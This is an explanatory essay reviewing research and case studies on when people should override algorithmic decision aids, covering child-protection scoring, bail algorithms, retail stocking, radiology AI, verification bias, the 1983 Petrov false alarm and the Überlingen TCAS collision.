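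The 29% might change with a stronger model, though. If the model mainly stops making the errors that people notice easily, the remaining errors will be harder to catch. If its errors look odd to people, they may catch more of them. The May and October studies used different questions, models and raters, so comparing them can't settle this.

It is also unclear whether people's errors would come to resemble a stronger model's as much as they did Sonnet's and Gemini's. The effect appeared with two models and two kinds of help, so there is no reason to assume that it would disappear with a stronger model. It would reduce overall accuracy less with a more reliable model, because people would have fewer errors to adopt. But if people are there to catch the model's rare serious mistakes, the effect would make them less able to do so.

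The results on research proposals suggest that a generally stronger model is not necessarily a more reliable aid for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the group's index of general capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. An operator who deferred to those two because of their general scores would have accepted work that Epoch AI considers below standard.

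## Overrides in working organisations and in emergencies

The researchers who ran these experiments knew the right answer to nearly every question they asked, but working organisations often don't, as when airport screeners let a bag through unopened. Field studies therefore need another way to judge whether overrides helped, and the reliability of their results depends largely on the method they choose.

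### Wrong risk scores at a child-protection hotline

Staff at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to send to an investigator. In August 2016, the county gave them a decision aid that uses a family's government records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely the children are to be taken from their home or reported again. When the score for removal was 18 or higher, the aid labelled the call "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

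The county later found that a technical fault had put wrong inputs into the calculation, often zeros in place of the recorded values. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. Showing staff wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical, so the fault allowed a rare natural test. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. If staff had just followed the display, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not that score was right.

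| Calls | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| All calls labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Calls labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |

Staff followed mistaken "mandatory" labels only nine percentage points less often than "mandatory" labels overall. They still investigated more than half of the calls with mistaken labels, compared with about 45% of all calls. They were much better at noticing when a score was too low. They investigated calls that should have been labelled "mandatory" at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

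Staff could do this because they had evidence that the faulty score left out. They heard what the caller said and could still find the correct information in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the aid existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

The aid had misread facts that were on file, so people could find its errors here by looking. The study doesn't show whether staff could also spot a wrong prediction made from correct inputs. The comparison may also be flawed. Some recalculated scores differed from the displayed ones because the records had changed since the call, for example when the county identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes mattered less than the fault. But if investigations led to changes that raised the recalculated score, staff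 would look better at spotting scores that were too low than they were.

The study mainly measured adherence, meaning how often staff did what the score suggested. The only outcome it measured was whether the investigator opened a case for the family. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others. This is evidence that the recalculated scores were more accurate than the displayed ones. It is weaker evidence that staff chose well among the calls, because families at higher risk would have had more cases opened even if staff had picked calls to investigate at random. Nobody followed up the children in the calls that staff decided not to investigate.

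### A trial that followed children to hospital

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, also measured what happened to the children. They ran a trial of a similar aid in another US county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of going into foster care. The trial covered 4,681 children, whose records Grimon and Mills linked to later hospital visits.

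Children whose teams had the score were 21% less likely to go into hospital with an injury. The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, so the improvement came from choosing different children. But teams with the score didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score changed what they discussed, since they mentioned who had custody and what was new in the family's situation slightly more often. The score was based only on the family's history, but the teams also knew what the caller had just reported.

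The trial shows that the aid helped the teams. It is less certain whether the teams improved on the aid, because the law did not allow a group in which the score alone decided. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in such a group, using the children whose teams had no score. They supposed that the algorithm would select the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. Where the algorithm and the team agreed, they used the child's actual outcome. Where only the team had chosen to investigate, they assumed the child would have been just as well off without a visit, which favours the algorithm. Where only the algorithm would have selected the child, they tried a range of values for how much a visit might have helped.

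Under realistic assumptions about the benefit of a visit, teams with the score did slightly better than this favourable version of the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and algorithm together outperformed either alone, although only the comparison with people alone comes from a randomised trial, and the other relies on a model.

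The trial also provides some evidence about individual overrides. Among children with the highest score, 20, who were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams did not have the aid. It was only about 0.1 above when teams saw the score and still decided against investigating. The difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it suggests that teams who went against a score of 20 usually had a good reason. If so, forcing them to investigate every such child would have gained little.

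### Bail judges against an algorithm

Most bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States did worse than their decision aid. These judges decide which defendants to release before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores this risk and recommends release or detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

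Only defendants who are free can miss a court date or commit a new crime, so when the algorithm recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out who was right. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the way the court assigns cases, which depends on who is working that shift. Judges on comparable shifts therefore see similar defendants.

If one judge releases nearly everyone whom the algorithm rates as low-risk, that judge's cases show how often low-risk defendants in general commit misconduct, including those whom stricter judges would jail. If there is no such judge, one can plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of low-risk defendants they release, draw a straight line through the points and extend it to 100%. This method gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm would release and 14.7% for all defendants.

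Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a range of risk scores, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates. They could then compare a judge who released 80% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80% it rated safest. Keeping the release rate the same separates skill from leniency, so a stricter judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

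By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of six percentage points. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although this estimate has a standard error of 14 points.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Releasing everyone would have lowered that rate to 14.7% but raised the number of incidents from about 13 to almost 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit them.

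The method assumes that the straight line continues to hold where there are few or no observations. Angelova and colleagues therefore tried a version that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result also hardly changed when serious crimes counted for more than missed court dates, so the judges were probably not just concentrating on the worst offences.

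### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, but they were hard to identify because the estimates for individual judges were noisy. To compare stronger and weaker judges, Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the stronger group if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. That group therefore probably included some judges who did worse than the algorithm. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

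The stronger judges did not override less often than the other judges, and they overrode at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, sex, race, party and having a law degree made no clear difference to which group a judge was in. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

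The stronger judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs noted by court staff, which predict more. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

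So having information the aid lacks can make an operator's decisions worse. The earlier laboratory calculations assumed that operators know how much weight to give their own evidence, but most of these judges apparently didn't. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which of the extra facts matter, but did not test whether this works.

An organisation that wanted to keep only the good overrides couldn't pick the better judges by seniority or by how often they disagreed with the algorithm. It would have to estimate each judge's results, and even with several years of data those estimates were too uncertain to rank individuals reliably.

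### Keeping products on the shelf

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a retail chain that sells replacement car parts. A decision aid recommended removing certain products from certain shops, and the same merchant could overrule it on different products and keep them. For each product, the experiment randomly assigned some shops to follow the aid and let the merchants decide for the others. It could therefore measure the same product's results under both the merchants' decisions and the aid's, a comparison the bail study could only estimate.

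Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the effect depended on how long a product had been on the market:

| Stage of the product's life | Effect of merchants' overrides on profit |
|---|---|
| Growth | Increased |
| Maturity | Reduced |
| Decline | Reduced |

A likely reason is that the aid has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, while a merchant may know, for example, that more cars of a certain model will soon need the part. An older product's sales history already contains most of the relevant information, so a merchant who overrides the aid to keep the product may be relying on hope or habit.

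The chain could therefore have gained from letting merchants overrule the aid only on products in the growth stage, though that might leave them with very few decisions. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment on car parts in which only 521 of 17,476 products were in that stage.

The later experiment also let merchants adjust the sales forecasts that went into the algorithm, instead of rejecting its answer, and the algorithm then worked out how much stock to hold. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, reports that profits rose by 4.92% on average, with the largest gains for products with high margins, little past data or large suppliers. The experiments differed in other ways too, so one can't be sure that changing inputs is better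 than overriding outputs. But adjusting a forecast does let a merchant contribute one fact without having to work out how it should change the stock level.

The same editors describe two other field studies with opposite results. In an experiment on loan applications by Wang and colleagues, people and an algorithm together did better than either alone in all four versions tested. The gain was larger when people used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a reason to override it. Garcia and colleagues studied hotel managers who received price recommendations and could leave their prices unchanged with almost no effort. The managers had useful information that the algorithm lacked, but they changed prices too rarely, and letting the algorithm set them would have earned more. A manager who leaves a price unchanged overrides any recommendation to change it, even without deciding that the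 recommendation was wrong.

### Doctors and AI in daily practice

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compares the two sides directly. The study includes 959 injured patients whose X-rays were read by radiologists with an AI available to use at their discretion. The AI alone was right on 94.1% of 1,143 cases, and the radiologists with the AI were right on 93.4%. They disagreed on 144 cases, and the published figures show how those disagreements turned out:

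| Radiologist's decision | Radiologist right (correct overrides) | AI right (harmful overrides) |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed a fracture that the AI had marked | 31 | 57 |
| Reported a fracture that the AI had not marked | 37 | 19 |
| Total | 68 | 76 |

The overall difference of eight cases could easily be due to chance, and both were right for 96.5% of patients. But radiologists were right about two-thirds of the time when they added a fracture the AI hadn't marked, and only about a third of the time when they dismissed one it had. Dismissing the AI's findings as often as they did would be worthwhile only if a false alarm were almost twice as bad as a missed fracture. A hospital with these results might ask for a second opinion before a radiologist dismisses a marked fracture, but let radiologists add fractures as before.

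Some of these may not have been overrides in the strict sense, because a radiologist free to ignore the AI may not have looked at its answer. The error counts are also doubtful. The AI made 68 errors and the radiologists 76, which add up to exactly the 144 disagreements and imply that both never made the same mistake on a case. That is hard to believe, and it would happen if the researchers counted every agreement as correct. Both accuracy figures would then be too high, but the difference of eight cases would not change.

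Other studies have found much stronger support for the doctors' judgement. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output differed from the radiologist's report in some way on 546 of 650 scans. A chest radiologist reviewed the differences and agreed with the original report in all but two. The AI may have been worse at this task. But a reviewer with the same training looking at the same scan may also make the same mistakes as the first radiologist, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a later diagnosis would be.

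*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports on LungIMPACT, a large trial of AI for chest X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the person reading the image had disagreed, 94% of all the disagreements. They counted far more false alarms by the AI than missed findings, and readers said they could dismiss most of the false alarms quickly.

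Yet readers dismissed positive AI results for some patients who were later diagnosed with cancer. The trial's researchers knew of only a few cases in which review showed that the reader had definitely made an error. A reader can reasonably dismiss a result given what the image shows and still be wrong about the patient. The researchers want to find out whether combining the AI's findings with a patient's other risk factors could identify such cases earlier.

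### Why an organisation may never find out

Few organisations review their disagreements as thoroughly as that trial did. Without such a review, an operator's decisions can determine which of the aid's mistakes are discovered. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, call this *verification bias* and model it with the example of a doctor who decides whether to perform a biopsy after seeing a machine's recommendation. The biopsy result shows whether the machine was right, but if the doctor decides against a biopsy, the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same.

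Suppose the machine recommends a biopsy for 30 patients. The doctor agrees in 20 cases, and 12 of those patients have cancer. The doctor dismisses the other ten recommendations, so those patients don't get biopsies. From the biopsy results, the machine's recommendations seem to be right 60% of the time. But the true figure is 40% if none of the ten dismissed patients has cancer, and 73% if all of them do. The doctor's records would be the same in both cases, at least until some of the dismissed patients became ill.

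Doctors don't necessarily learn how good a machine is by seeing more cases. In De Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the doctor always does what seems best for the current patient and never follows the machine just to learn how good it is. They show that such a doctor may stay undecided forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever ignoring it completely. The doctor may also become convinced that the machine is better when it isn't.

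This gives a reason for persistent overriding other than a dislike of machines. People who overrule a machine often also miss the chance to learn from it, according to *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, an article from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work. The journal's editors add that, in the model, long uncertainty suggests a better machine and persistent overriding a worse one. An organisation might use that as a clue, but it would still need to find out which overrides were right.

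Which decision keeps people from learning whether they were right depends on the job. A doctor who decides against a biopsy doesn't find out what it would have shown, and a judge who detains a defendant doesn't find out what that person would have done if released. In the bail study, slightly more than half of the overrides were detentions that the algorithm had advised against. A judge could therefore make many harmful overrides like these without ever seeing that they were mistakes. Judges do see their mistakes when defendants they released commit crimes, which could easily teach them to detain too many people.

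The field studies suggest ways to get the missing answers. The car-parts chain let the aid decide in some shops. The lung trial used expert review of the disagreements and follow-up for later cancers. An agency that can't leave decisions to the aid could check on a random sample of the cases in which staff rejected the aid's advice and took no action. The sample has to be random because the cases that come to light on their own are mostly those that ended badly.

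### The missile warning of 1983

In some emergencies, the operator must decide within minutes or seconds, and the situation may never occur again. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow. Its computers, which analysed data from satellites designed to detect American missile launches, reported one launch and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

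A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders needed part of that time to decide how to respond. Petrov told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he reached his decision about five minutes after the alarm began. He reported the alarm as false.

He had two pieces of evidence besides the satellite warning. The warning showed only five missiles, but he had learned to expect a massive first strike, and five missiles would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Soviet ground radar also showed no attack. This was weak evidence at first, because ground radar can't see over the horizon and would have detected real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did.

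Petrov did not know how often the system raised false alarms. He knew it was new, and he distrusted it because he thought the military had put it into service too early. But the computers gave the warning their highest reliability rating. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov later described his decision as a 50-50 guess, but he still had a reason to report a false alarm because the two possible errors were not equally bad. Wrongly reporting an attack might have led his country to fire nuclear weapons at an enemy that had not attacked, while wrongly reporting a false alarm would have lost it some minutes of warning before ground radar showed the missiles. Real attacks are also so rare that even a good system's warnings will mostly be false, although relations in 1983 were tense enough that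 Petrov couldn't rule out an attack.

Petrov's decision was therefore easier to justify than his confidence in it would suggest, but its effect on the outcome is less clear. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted a report of five missiles or waited for the radar.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with a crew of two were converging at the same altitude over southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

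The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
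| 13 | The Boeing crew reports that it is descending because of TCAS |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the crew kept descending, as the controller had told them to. The Boeing crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds after the instruction to climb, and could have changed course easily for only a small part of that time. Their main source of independent evidence was the controller, who could see both aircraft on radar but did not know which TCAS instructions either crew had received. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of his conflict-warning system. He also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was coming from the left. The crew could see its lights, but it is hard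 to judge another aircraft's height at night.

The crew had no error rate for TCAS to compare with the controller's. Large airliners had used the system for years, and simulations had shown that it greatly reduced the risk of collision when pilots followed it. In this case, the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had obeyed it. But the BFU found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had no clear instruction to follow it over a controller.

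Overriding TCAS is also riskier than overriding most aids. A doctor who rejects an AI's diagnosis doesn't change the patient's illness, but when the Tupolev crew rejected the instruction to climb, they made the Boeing's instruction to descend wrong as well. A pilot considering an override therefore has to judge what the other crew is about to do, and TCAS has better information about that than the pilot or the controller.

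### Judging a decision by its result

The result of a decision depends partly on things the person couldn't know, so the results alone don't show that Petrov was right to distrust his machine or that the Tupolev crew was wrong to distrust theirs. Petrov would have had the same reasons if five real missiles had been on their way. The Boeing crew followed TCAS's instructions and also died, but few people would say that this made their decision unsound.

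The outcome of a single override is weak evidence of whether it was well reasoned. If half of all overrides were well reasoned and turned out right 80% of the time, while the other half were rash and turned out right 40% of the time, then 100 overrides would include 40 well-reasoned successes and 20 rash ones. A third of the successes would be rash, and a quarter of the 40 failures would be well reasoned.

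Over many similar cases, these differences would show up in the results, as they did for the bail judges. Petrov's situation happened only once, so his decision has to be judged by the evidence he had, the time he had to get more, and how bad each mistake would have been.

To judge overrides when aircraft are at risk of colliding, one can compare policies instead of single decisions. If a pilot sometimes follows the controller and sometimes the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, the other crew cannot know what to expect, even if each choice seems reasonable at the time. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, changed its procedures to make clear that pilots should follow a TCAS instruction even when it conflicts with a controller's.
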